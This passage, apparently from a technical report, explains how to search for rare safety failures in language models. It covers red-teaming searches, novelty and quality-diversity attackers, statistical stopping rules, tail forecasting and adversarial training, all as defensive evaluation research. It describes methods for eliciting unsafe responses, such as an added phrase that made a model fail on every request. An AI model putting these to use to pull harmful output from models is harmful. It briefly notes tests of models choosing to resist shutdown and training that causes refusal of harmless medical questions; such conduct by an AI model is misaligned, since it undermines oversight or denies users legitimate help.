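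To avoid neglecting kinds of reasoning it has hardly tested, the program gives the planner a score for each:

score = failure rate so far + √(ln(total questions) / questions of this kind)

Suppose the search has tried 100 questions, including 25 about the order of events, four of which led to failures, and three about who said something, none of which did. Each kind's score is its failure rate plus a bonus that is larger for kinds tested less. The scores are 0.16 + 0.43 = 0.59 for the order of events and 0 + 1.24 = 1.24 for who said something, so the less tested kind ranks higher. A near miss counts as half a failure.

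Khairy and colleagues compared versions of the system on five transcripts, with 200 questions per run and three runs per transcript.

| Version | Questions that led to a failure |
|---|---|
| Full system | 7.1% |
| One question at a time instead of ten | 6.5% |
| Without the scores for little-tested kinds | 6.2% |
| Judge scores faithfulness only | 5.2% |
| All 200 questions written at once | 4.5% |
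| Kinds of reasoning chosen at random | 2.9% |

The full system found about 2.5 times as many failures per question as random choice. The two found about the same number in the first round, but by round 15 the full system found 3.5 times as many, as one would expect if the planner was learning from the results.

Feedback accounted for only some of the gain, since writing all 200 questions at once without it already raised the rate from 2.9% to 4.5%. The full system found about 1.6 times as many failures as that version. Removing the exploration scores made no statistically significant difference, and neither did asking one question at a time, which took more than four times as long. With only five transcripts, the experiment could easily have missed small effects.

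The method would need changes before it could find very rare failures. With 200 random questions, the planner should have about six failures to learn from at a failure rate of 2.9%, but only 0.1 on average at the medicine pool's rate of 0.05%. The program also marks a kind of reasoning as dead after four questions without a failure. Even if 10% of those questions led to failures, there would be a 66% chance of seeing none in four. Counting near misses could help the medicine tester more than it helped here. For example, her judge could give partial credit to answers with a slightly high dose, to guide the search before it found a dangerous one.

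All the search models and the judge were versions of GPT-5.2, and one of the three assistants was GPT-5.2-chat. A judge may overlook mistakes it would have made itself, or prefer text like its own. This could make GPT-5.2-chat look better than it is and lead the planner away from failures both models miss. On 20 transcripts, the judge found failures in 5.2% of GPT-5.2-chat's answers, compared with 10.1% for GPT-4.1 and 15.3% for GPT-4.1-mini.

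Khairy and colleagues checked the judge against ratings by three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a model from another company. On 90 new answers, 85% of the judge's flags were right, and it caught 81% of the bad answers. But two-thirds of these answers were deliberately weak or corrupted, so the share of correct flags would probably be lower in a search where few answers are bad. In another check, a model inserted one factual error into each of 239 good answers. The judge caught 92% of the errors overall but only 79% of the changed numbers, which is worrying for a tester looking for wrong doses.

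The researchers also tested models on questions that had caused other models to fail. Questions that had exposed failures in the two weaker GPT models made GPT-5.2-chat fail 17–20% of the time, three to four times its usual rate. This supports using an older model's failures as seeds.

### Searching the responses to one prompt

New questions don't help much when the failure is a rare response to an ordinary question. If a prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an unsafe answer, a tester has only a 6% chance of seeing one after sampling 64 responses, and a 64% chance after sampling 1,024. The tester would also have to read hundreds of nearly identical safe answers to find it.

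*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* proposes a way to search those responses using fewer tokens. The program starts 1,024 responses to a prompt and stops each after 64 tokens. It keeps 256 and extends each by 64 tokens, then keeps 64 and extends each by 128, and finally keeps 16 and extends each by up to 256. This takes about 94,000 tokens, or 18% of what generating all 1,024 responses at full length would take.

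At each stage, the program looks for the set of partial responses with the highest value of

average quality + λ × average distance between pairs

where quality is how probable the model finds the text, distance comes from the model's activations, and λ sets the weight given to variety. Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so the program adds responses one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the total most. This guarantees at least half of the best possible value.

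The method moves away from responses it already has. The researchers hoped that most of these were refusals and that unsafe responses lay elsewhere. This is not relevance feedback, because the method selects without a safety judge. The researchers could have used a judge to favour harmful beginnings, but the search would then have tended to miss unsafe responses that the judge fails to recognise.

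The method was tested on four open models and four collections of harmful requests. With 16 responses per request, it found at least one unsafe response for 83% of requests on average, compared with 45% for 16 ordinary samples. With 64 responses, the figures were 96% and 70%. Sampling 1,024 complete responses also found an unsafe response for about 96% of requests.

Comparing equal numbers of responses favours the new method, because producing its 16 responses takes as many tokens as about 184 ordinary ones. The comparison is still fair if people have to read the responses, since reading usually costs far more than generating text. The comparison with 1,024 samples is fairer in terms of computation. The new method produced 64 responses in 8% to 29% of the time those samples took, depending on the model and the length of the responses.

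The method also has trouble when failures are very rare. For a larger model, Qwen3-32B, even 1,024 samples included an unsafe response for only 56% of the requests in one collection, and the new method found one for 43% with 64 responses. After the researchers added the same short phrase to every request, the new method found an unsafe response for 100% of them. Changing the prompt and varying the response can therefore work well together, though a failure that needs an unusual addition to the prompt may never affect an ordinary user.

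The method would probably work less well on the medicine assistant because it relies on refusals looking different from compliance. The program might discard a response with a dangerous dose as a near-copy of one with the correct dose. The tester could have a program extract the dose from each response and compare the doses instead of the full texts.

### When the search keeps finding the same failure

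A search of a fixed pool has to look elsewhere once it has found all 50 failures in group A, but a generator can keep writing questions about children's doses indefinitely. If every failure earns a reward, nothing discourages it from repeating itself. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a single harmfulness score can keep selecting one successful family of attacks.

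One remedy is to reward novelty as well as harm. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists several methods that do this, including curiosity-driven red teaming, an earlier approach that adds a novelty goal to reinforcement learning. A simple version of the reward would be

reward = harm + w × (1 − highest similarity to an earlier failure)

Suppose an answer that gives another wrong dose for a child has a harm score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 to an earlier failure. A dangerous answer about drug interactions has a harm score of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.3. With w, the weight on novelty, at 0, the wrong dose gets the higher reward. With w at 0.5, the wrong dose gets 0.93 and the drug interaction answer gets 1.05, so the search turns to drug interactions. But with w at 3, the drug interaction answer gets 2.8 and a harmless answer unlike any earlier failure gets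 3, so the search starts to collect harmless answers because they are new.

If the similarity measure compares wording, a generator can earn the novelty reward by asking about the same dose in Spanish. Zhao et al. (2025) report in *DiveR-CT* that their method produces more varied test prompts than earlier methods at a range of success rates, and is less prone to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

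Another remedy is to keep an archive sorted by type. In the MAP-Elites algorithm, the archive is a grid, and each cell holds the best item found so far of one type. The program picks an item from the grid, changes it, tests the result, and works out which cell the new item belongs in. The new item replaces the one already there if it is better. Rainbow Teaming, published in 2024, applied this idea to prompts for language models.

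For the medicine assistant, the rows might be kinds of patient and the columns kinds of mistake. A new example of a wrong dose for a child would be compared only with other wrong doses for children, so it could not replace a weaker example about drug interactions in pregnancy. The search would also keep returning to every cell. This works well for finding many kinds of failure but poorly for collecting all the examples of one kind, since the archive would keep only one failure from group A.

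A full grid can also give a false impression of coverage. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), which uses a five-by-five grid, warns that two items in the same cell may mean very different things, and that new types may not fit anywhere in the grid. *T-MAP* (2026), which applies the method to agents, cautions that filling the archive is not a definitive measure of diversity, so it also measures how much the agents' actions and the wording and meaning of the prompts vary.

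Recent work changes what the archive contains. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) stores named strategies instead of the text of prompts, which gives the program fewer possibilities to explore but makes the results easier for people to understand. *Manifold of Failure* (2026), a successor to Rainbow Teaming, uses MAP-Elites to map the regions where a model fails and compares these maps across models. The medicine tester could use such a map to learn how far a failure extends, not just to collect examples of it.

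All these grids require someone to choose the types in advance, which is hard when the aim is to find failures that nobody has thought of. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* avoids this by grouping prompts with similar text into "species", so new groups can appear during the search. But because the groups depend on the prompts' text, they could still separate failures that have the same cause and combine failures that have different causes but similarly worded prompts.

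## Deciding when to stop and estimating what remains

Two lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit searched almost 40,000 documents using STAIRS, an IBM program that retrieved documents by the words they contained. They searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found about 20% (Blair and Maron, 1985, *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*).

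The lawyers made 51 requests, which two paralegals turned into queries. After each search, the lawyers judged the results and could ask for another search, stopping only when they stated in writing that they were satisfied. Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be too large to manage. Blair and Maron instead sampled parts of the collection that they expected to be rich in relevant documents, and the lawyers judged these samples without knowing where the documents came from.

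This method could not count relevant documents outside the sampled parts, so the 20% is an estimated upper bound on recall. Blair and Maron thought they might have found fewer than half of the missed documents.

The lawyers had little reason to suspect a problem, since 79% of the documents they received were relevant. But the missing documents often used different words. The lawyers searched for an "accident", but people involved in it had called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". In another case, Blair and Maron traced a device called "trap correction" through documents that called it the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". Each discovery led to the next, and they stopped after more than 40 hours because they ran out of time.

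A modern embedding would probably connect "accident" with "difficulty" more easily than STAIRS could. But the person testing the medicine assistant faces the same problem when her search stops finding failures. She may have found nearly all of them, or only the kinds her search can reach.

### Why the search's own results are not enough

Suppose the tester has found all 50 failures in group A, the wrong painkiller doses for children. She then reads the 500 unread answers most similar to them, and all 500 are safe. This is good evidence that no similar failures remain, but almost no evidence about group B, the dangerous drug combinations, because group B answers had no realistic chance of being among the 500.

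The share of failures among the answers she reads is an equally poor estimate of the base rate. If she finds 75 failures in 3,000 targeted readings, her hit rate is 2.5%, 50 times the pool's base rate. Molinari and Esuli (2023), in *SALτ*, show how large this difference can be in a document search that always selects the highest-scoring items. After 2,000 labels, half of the labelled documents were relevant, compared with 5.8% of the unlabelled ones. After 23,149 labels, the shares were 28.4% and 0.2%.

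The tester could instead add up the classifier's estimated probabilities for all the unread answers, but the classifier learned to make those estimates from the same selected examples. Molinari and Esuli illustrate the problem with 10,000 artificial items in four clusters, two of them relevant. They started a search with two items from one relevant cluster and ten irrelevant items. After 500 more labels, the classifier greatly underestimated the share of relevant items in the other relevant cluster, which the search had never sampled.

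An estimate of the total can be nearly right by accident. In the document search, the classifier estimated after 2,000 labels that 4.8% of the unlabelled documents were relevant, close to the true 5.8%. Molinari and Esuli attribute this to two errors that partly cancelled out. The classifier tended to overestimate how many documents were relevant, because its training set contained so many relevant ones, but it underestimated the number in groups missing from that set. After 8,000 labels, its estimate was 6.3% when the true figure was 1.3%.

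Many stopping rules nevertheless rely on results like these. The knee method, which Molinari and Esuli describe, plots the number of relevant documents found against the number read and stops where the curve flattens sharply. In the medicine pool, the curve would flatten once the search had exhausted group A, at a recall of 50%. Molinari and Esuli's own rule corrects the classifier's probabilities before it estimates recall. It sometimes stopped too early, so they added a safety margin, which raises the target to 96% when the user asks for 80%. The margin is a rule of thumb, and it is hard to know in advance whether it is enough for a pool with a hidden group B.

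### Sampling the unread answers

A random sample of the unread answers avoids this problem, because it can include failures of any kind. Suppose the company gives the tester time to read 6,000 answers. She uses the first 3,000 for a feedback search and finds 75 failures, all 50 in group A and 25 in group B. She then reads 3,000 random answers from the remaining 197,000, and all of them are safe.

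If a share p of the unread answers is unsafe, the chance that n random ones are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here the limit is 3/3,000 = 0.1%, so up to 197 failures may remain among the 197,000 unread answers. She has found 75 of at most 272 failures (75 + 197), so she can guarantee a recall of only 28%.

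The 95% means that if more than 197 failures remained, there would be less than a 5% chance of finding none in a sample like hers. The calculation also assumes a perfect judge. If the judge caught only 90% of failures, the limit would rise to 219.

In fact, only 25 failures remain, and her recall is 75%. There is a 68% chance that 3,000 random answers contain none of the 25. That chance would still be 22% if 100 failures remained, so finding none is only weak evidence that 25 remain rather than 100. The table shows what we could conclude from larger samples if every answer in them were safe.

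| Random answers read, all safe | Failures that may remain | Guaranteed recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 197 | 28% |
| 6,000 | 99 | 43% |
| 12,000 | 49 | 60% |
| 23,600 | 25 | 75% |
| 59,100 | 10 | 88% |

To guarantee 75%, she would need about 23,600 safe answers in a row. A more exact calculation, which accounts for her never drawing the same answer twice, reduces this to about 21,400.

She would probably not get such a sample, however. With 25 failures left in the pool, 23,600 random answers would contain three of them on average, and the chance of drawing none is about 4%. A search that has just reached 75% recall will therefore nearly always fail a test designed to prove 75% recall. If only five failures remained, which would mean 94% recall, she would still have only about a 53% chance of passing.

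A sample that contains a failure is still useful, but it gives a higher limit. With one failure in 3,000, the best single estimate is 66 failures among the 197,000 answers, and the 95% limit is about 311. Her guaranteed recall would fall to about 20%, with the new failure counted as found.

Showing that a search has missed a lot takes much less reading. Suppose she had found only group A, and followed Blair and Maron's approach by sampling 200 of 1,000 answers about drug interactions. If all 30 failures in group B were among the 1,000, she could expect to find six. She would estimate that this cluster alone contained 30 failures, and that her recall was at most 50/80, or 63%. Her true recall would be 50%, because she had also missed the isolated failures, which her sample doesn't measure. Sampling a suspicious cluster is therefore a good first check, since a few hundred readings may be enough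 to show that she should keep searching.

### Testing again after a failed test

If the random sample contains a failure, that failure can seed another round of search, followed by another sample. But stopping as soon as a sample contains no failures makes the final result too optimistic, because repeated sampling gives several chances to pass by luck (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021, *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*). Reviewers in legal cases often work this way, searching and sampling until a sample contains no relevant documents.

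For example, suppose 197 failures remain and the extra searching finds hardly any of them. Each sample of 3,000 has about a 5% chance of containing no failures, so the chance that at least one of five samples passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, although the tester would report 95% confidence. If she plans for five tests, she can allow each a 1% chance of error instead of 5%. The limit for each test then becomes about 4.6/n, so each sample must be about 50% larger to give the same limit.

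The same bias arises when a reviewer draws a single sample in advance but checks it repeatedly. Lewis and colleagues use a large collection in which every document is relevant, so reading half of it gives a recall of exactly 50%. The reviewer marks ten random documents, then reads through the collection and stops at the fifth marked one. On average, the reviewer has then read only 5/11 of the collection, or about 45%, because they stop as soon as estimated recall reaches 50%, even if that happens early by chance.

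### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Lewis and colleagues solve this by fixing the stopping point before the search begins. A reviewer first reads random documents until the sample contains r relevant ones. Different people then run the search without knowing which documents these are, and stop when they have found j of them. For a target recall t, j is the smallest whole number for which

sum, from k = 0 to j − 1, of C(r, k) × tᵏ × (1 − t)ʳ⁻ᵏ ≥ 95%

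where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from r. The left side is the chance that a search with recall t has found fewer than j of the sample's relevant documents. If that chance is at least 95%, a search that has found j of them has probably reached its target.

With 14 relevant documents in the sample and a target of 80%, the search has to find all 14. A search with 80% recall would have found all of them only 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%, of the time. Larger samples let the search leave some unfound:

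| Relevant documents in the random sample | Number the search must find | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 21 | 95% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

The rule works with any method of choosing documents, including AutoTAR, and it would not stop the search at the end of group A. About 30% of a random sample of the medicine pool's failures should come from group B, so a search that never reached group B would probably never find enough of the sample to stop. The tester would then learn that the search had missed some failures.

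Small samples can make the search very long, because it has to find almost every sampled document, including those that are hard to reach. Lewis and colleagues tested the rule on nine categories of Reuters news stories, with 100 random samples of each size. In one hard-to-classify category, the search with a sample of 14 relevant stories went through 759 of the collection's 805 batches in the worst case. Of the sizes they tried, a sample of 129 required the least reviewing in the worst case, including the reviewing needed to create the sample.

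When a category is rare, reviewing the sample is the largest part of the work. Stories about Algeria made up 0.24% of the collection, so finding each one at random meant reviewing about 410 irrelevant stories. For this category, the smallest sample required the least work overall.

Failures in the medicine pool are about five times rarer than that. For a target of 75%, the tester would need at least 11 randomly found failures, which would take about 22,000 random answers to find. This is close to the 23,600 safe answers required by the rule of three. With the random failures, she can keep searching until she passes, whereas a search that has already stopped may fail the rule-of-three test. But both methods require about ten times her original budget of 2,000 answers.

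Lewis and colleagues treat recall above the target as a waste of money, and note that a company in a lawsuit may not want to hand over more than the law requires. But a safety tester would welcome the extra failures. A larger sample would mainly help her avoid reading most of the pool to find the last one or two sampled failures.

Their guarantee also assumes that the labels in the sample are right. Under an earlier rule by Cormack and Grossman, the search must find all ten randomly chosen relevant documents before it can stop. Lewis and colleagues point out that a single wrong label could then have a large effect. If the tester mistakenly labelled a safe answer about sunscreen as a failure, her search might have to go through most of the pool to reach it.

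### Weighting the answers from a targeted search

The tester can also build randomness into the search itself. Instead of always taking the highest-scoring answers, a program gives every answer some chance of selection, with higher chances for higher scores, and records those chances. She can then estimate the number of failures in the pool as

estimated total = sum of 1 / (chance of selection) over the failures found

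A failure that had a one in five chance of selection counts as five, because on average four others like it went unread.

Suppose a classifier gives high scores to 10,000 of 200,000 answers, and these contain 70 of the 100 failures. The other 190,000 answers contain 30. A reviewer reads a random 2,000 answers from the high-scoring group and 1,000 from the rest, so each failure found counts as 5 in the first group and 190 in the second. On average, the reviewer finds 14 failures in the first group and about 0.16 in the second, which gives 14 × 5 + 0.16 × 190 ≈ 100, the correct total.

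A single estimate can still be far off. There is an 85% chance that she finds no failures in the low-scoring group and estimates a total of around 70. If she finds one, her estimate will be around 260. The method is right on average, but when the search has missed a rare group, the estimate depends on a few answers with very large weights. She could make it more stable by reading more low-scoring answers, but she would then find fewer failures.

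Li and Kanoulas published a more elaborate version for document review in 2020, in which each document's chance of selection changes as the review proceeds. Lewis and colleagues call such methods "interventional" because they control which documents people read, and note that users of commercial review software often can't change how it selects documents. Molinari and Esuli add that these methods usually require more reading but give a safer estimate of recall.

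Reweighting the results of an ordinary greedy search afterwards cannot produce a valid estimate, because the search gives some answers no chance of selection and the tester has no information about others like them. She therefore has to decide before the search starts whether she wants an estimate.

### When 3,000 answers are worth fewer

The rule of three treats 3,000 answers as 3,000 independent pieces of evidence. This is correct when the tester draws the questions one at a time from a fixed pool, even if the failures are clustered in that pool. But if she writes 300 questions and has a model rephrase each one ten times, the answers are not independent, because an assistant that answers one version of a question safely will probably answer the others safely too.

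The formula for a panel of judges with correlated errors also applies to each group of rephrased questions. If the ten answers in a group have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent answers, so all 3,000 are equivalent to about 545. If all 3,000 are safe, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.55%, compared with 0.1% if the answers were independent.

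Test sets written by people often have this problem. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, embedded the prompts from 15 test sets or parts of test sets and found that all of them were more clustered than random points would be. They then built a statistical model to correct for it:

1. The program considers many possible numbers of clusters, from one to the number of prompts.
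2. For each number, it groups the prompts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
3. It assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same chance of success, and estimates that chance from the results.
4. It gives more weight to the groupings that explain the results better, and averages the success rate over the clusters, counting each cluster equally.

A "success" here is a successful attack. Llewellyn and colleagues tested the method on four sets of attacks against two small open models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the same factors applied to the tester's 3,000 answers, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to between 0.13% and 0.56%.

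The correction can also change which model looks safer. In one set of attacks, the ordinary average was 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia, and the corrected rates were 26% and 24%. But with clusters that people had labelled by hand, the rates were 20% and 23%, which reversed the order. The result evidently depends on who or what groups the prompts.

The medicine tester would have to adapt the method. She cares how often users receive a dangerous answer, so a cluster of 4,000 common questions should count for more than a cluster of ten unusual ones. The experiments also had success rates of about 4% to 70%, far above her base rate.

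More surprisingly, the corrected uncertainty ranges were narrower than the ordinary ones in all eight comparisons, at least with the researchers' main embedding, although fewer independent samples might be expected to make them wider. The model estimates the average over the clusters in the test set and leaves out the uncertainty about which clusters the test set includes. That may be reasonable for comparing two models on the same questions, but a tester worried about an undiscovered group B needs the wider range.

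### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A sample with no failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but it doesn't show how close any prompt came to failing. Jones and colleagues measure this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour.

They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest ones among many more prompts. First they convert each probability p into a score:

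score = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. The method assumes that among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. It fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to higher scores.

The assumption has a simple consequence. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest expected probability shrinks by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest probability is 10⁻⁸ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. The tenth-highest marks the top 1% and the highest marks the top 0.1%, so a tenfold step has halved the exponent. The forecast continues the pattern:

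| Number of prompts | Highest expected probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² (1%) |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ (10%) |

A tester who read one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failures. She could still learn from the forecast that, among 100,000 prompts, there is likely to be one that produces a failure in about a tenth of its answers.

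The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values approach one of three standard patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel distribution, one of the three, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. The theory makes this choice plausible but doesn't prove that a particular set of prompts will follow the Gumbel distribution.

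From the same line, they forecast three quantities. The first is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. Another is the share of prompts whose probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The last is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. With 100,000 prompts that each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, it is 63%.

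### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 prompts about each, designed to elicit harmful information. They calculated the probability of a specific harmful sentence, or of one key word in it, directly from the tested model's word probabilities, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results for larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000.

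They also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose misaligned actions, such as resisting a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. For this test they varied the system prompt, using 100,000 versions that gave the model different jobs and personalities.

The log-normal forecasts, made for comparison, fit a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

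| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: highest probability | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Harmful information: share of prompts above a threshold | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Harmful information: chance of at least one failure | 1.29 | 2.52 |
| Misaligned choices: highest probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The log-normal forecasts did worse because the shape of the bell curve depends mostly on ordinary prompts, which are a poor guide to the riskiest ones. In the first row, the log-normal forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten. In a safety test, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The two methods had similar errors when the researchers combined several multiple-choice questions into one measure.

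An average error of 1.67 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 47. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. A tester who relied on one forecast could be badly misled.

Some of this error comes from chance differences between small tests, because the line depends on only ten prompts. When the researchers averaged the forecasts from many test sets, the error in the second row fell from 0.80 to 0.38 (from a factor of about six to about two). Larger tests also helped the line through the top ten more than they helped the log-normal method.

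A harmful answer can take many forms, so the probability of one specific sentence understates the risk. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained the key word. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 1.5. When no prompt in the test had reached a probability of 50% but one in the larger set did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. These forecasts are closer to what a tester needs, but they extended to at most 10,000 prompts, and a key word is only a rough sign of a useful answer.

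To use the method on the medicine assistant, the tester could draw 1,000 random questions from her pool and collect 100 answers to each. She couldn't read 100,000 answers, so a model would have to judge them. Its false alarms could easily produce some of the ten highest scores, but she could check the answers behind those scores herself. Jones and colleagues suggest saving computation by stopping early on prompts unlikely to reach the top ten.

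The forecast should not use questions found by the feedback search. The forecasting method treats the highest score among 1,000 prompts as typical of the riskiest one in 1,000, which is true only if the prompts are a random sample. Using ten questions that the search picked for being dangerous would make the forecast far too high.

### When the worst prompts are of another kind

These forecasts all assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the sources differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model and users may find new uses for it. If the tester drew her 1,000 questions only from parents, the forecast would apply to future questions from parents but not to questions from people combining prescription drugs.

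The forecast can be wrong even when the questions still come from the same source. Suppose one question in 10,000 concerns a particular pair of drugs, and the assistant answers these questions dangerously half the time. A random test of 1,000 questions has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. The ten highest scores would then come from other questions, perhaps about children's doses, and might lead to the earlier example's forecast that the riskiest of 100,000 questions gets a dangerous answer 10% of the time. But about ten of the 100,000 questions would concern the two drugs, and each would get a dangerous answer half the time.

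More answers to the same 1,000 questions would not reveal this, because none of the questions mentions the drugs. The tester would need more varied questions, or a seed from someone who knew that the combination was dangerous. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the behaviour of the most extreme prompts. They propose continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as new kinds of question appear.

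## Searching again after adversarial training

A company that learns of a failure usually tries to remove it with more training. Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that made it fail, paired with better responses. The medicine assistant's developers could collect the questions that led to wrong doses for children, write a correct answer to each, and train the assistant on the pairs. The tester then has a new model to search, and its failures may be distributed differently across inputs from those she found before.

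### How training rearranges the failures

Suppose the company trains the assistant on all 50 failures in group A, and the new version answers the same 200,000 questions. Its answers should improve most on questions like the training examples. The table shows one possible result, assuming the training causes no new failures.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (children's doses) | 50 | 2 |
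| Group B (drug combinations) | 30 | 24 |
| Isolated failures | 20 | 19 |
| All failures | 100 | 45 |
| Base rate | 0.05% | 0.0225% |
| Share with no unsafe neighbour | 20% | 47% |
| Neighbour rate | 42% | 17% |
| Neighbour rate divided by base rate | 840 | about 760 |

Training removed 55% of the failures across the whole pool, but if the tester checked only the 50 questions she had handed over, she would report that it had removed 96%.

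Group A's two survivors are now probably isolated. Each had three unsafe answers among its five nearest neighbours, and the chance that the other survivor is one of those three is 3/49, or 6%. Counting these two, 21 of the 45 remaining failures have no unsafe neighbour. Group B's failures each had two unsafe neighbours, and 24 of the 30 survive, so the survivors now average about 2 × 24/30 = 1.6 unsafe neighbours. The neighbour rate is therefore (24 × 1.6)/(45 × 5) = 17%.

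The ratio to the base rate barely changed, because both figures fell by similar proportions. Searching near a known failure is still far more efficient than reading at random, taking about six answers per failure compared with 4,400. But a search that found every failure except the isolated ones would have a recall of 80% in the old pool and only 53% in the new one.

These figures don't prove that the repair was narrow. Suppose training had instead removed a random 55% of all failures. Each unsafe neighbour would then have a 45% chance of surviving, so the neighbour rate would fall to 42% × 0.45 = 19%, and the ratio would stay at 840. About 37% of the survivors would have no unsafe neighbour. With a few dozen known failures, the tester could not distinguish these figures from those in the table. The two cases differ in which failures survive, since random removal would leave about 22 of group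 A's failures instead of two.

### Training on varied prompts

In some experiments, repairs have worked well beyond the training examples. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a small attacker model to write prompts that drew toxic responses from Gemma-2b-it, an open model from Google. They trained it as a GFlowNet, which learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, making it less likely to repeat the single best prompt. They then trained a fresh attacker on the successful prompts the first had found.

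Gemma wrote a refusal to each of 1,024 prompts from the two-stage attacker and 1,024 from each of five other methods. Six copies of Gemma were then trained, one on each set of refusals, and every copy was attacked with every method.

The two-stage attacker's prompts succeeded 85% of the time against the original model, but less than 4% of the time against the copy trained on them. That copy also resisted prompts from a model that had simply imitated five examples from existing collections, cutting their success rate from 18% to under 2%. The other five copies gained almost no resistance to the two-stage attacker, which still succeeded 81% to 92% of the time.

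Lee and colleagues conclude that their training set gives the best protection against other attackers trained by reinforcement learning. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because two of those attackers failed completely against all six copies, so their results can't be used to rank the copies.

A later paper found gaps in this repair. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, report that a GFlowNet attacker still tends to settle on a few easy kinds of failure. The example prompts they print from one such attacker are all ways of finding out where somebody is or lives. Their remedy makes adversarial training part of the search:

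1. Train an attacker against the current model and save the prompts that succeed.
2. Train the model to refuse all the prompts saved so far.
3. Return the attacker to its starting state and repeat.
4. At the end, train the original model on prompts from all the rounds together.

Once the model refuses the easy prompts, they stop earning a reward and the attacker has to find different ones. The extra training added about 6% to the computing time, and the variety of the prompts levelled off after five rounds. A generator that kept writing questions about children's doses could be redirected in the same way, by training a temporary copy of the medicine assistant to stop making that mistake. The tester would have to try the new prompts on the original assistant, since the temporary training could have caused some of the failures. In the experiments, about 89% of the prompts from Active Attacks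 also worked on the models without the extra training.

The table shows the share of attack prompts that failed to produce a harmful response, averaged over four small open models. The REINFORCE attacker is rewarded only for success, while the PPO + Novelty attacker is also rewarded for unfamiliar prompts.

| Model trained on prompts from | Attacked by REINFORCE | PPO + Novelty | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
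|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker (untrained) | 8% | 18% | 3% | 11% |
| REINFORCE | 100% | 83% | 63% | 45% |
| PPO + Novelty | 87% | 100% | 61% | 51% |
| GFlowNet | 93% | 84% | 98% | 72% |
| Active Attacks | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Adversarial training looks more effective when the test prompts come from the same attacker as the training prompts. A model trained on GFlowNet prompts blocked 98% of further GFlowNet prompts, but 28% of the prompts from Active Attacks still got through.

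The bottom row is the strongest evidence here that the repair was broad, but it mostly shows resistance to new attackers rather than new subjects. The first round of Active Attacks is an ordinary GFlowNet attack, so its training set probably includes prompts much like the GFlowNet ones. The Active Attacks prompts also include a request for ways into a secure network, which REINFORCE also generated repeatedly. Llama Guard 2 both rewarded the attackers and scored the final tests, so Yun and colleagues could not have noticed failures that it misses.

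The trained model may also score well partly because it refuses harmless questions. The classifier counted the prompt "What is the treatment of choice for tetanus patients?" as a successful attack, and training on such prompts teaches a model to refuse them. A model that refused every question would score 100% throughout the table. The trained model did about as well as before on six general tests of knowledge and reasoning, but these don't measure whether it still answers harmless medical questions.

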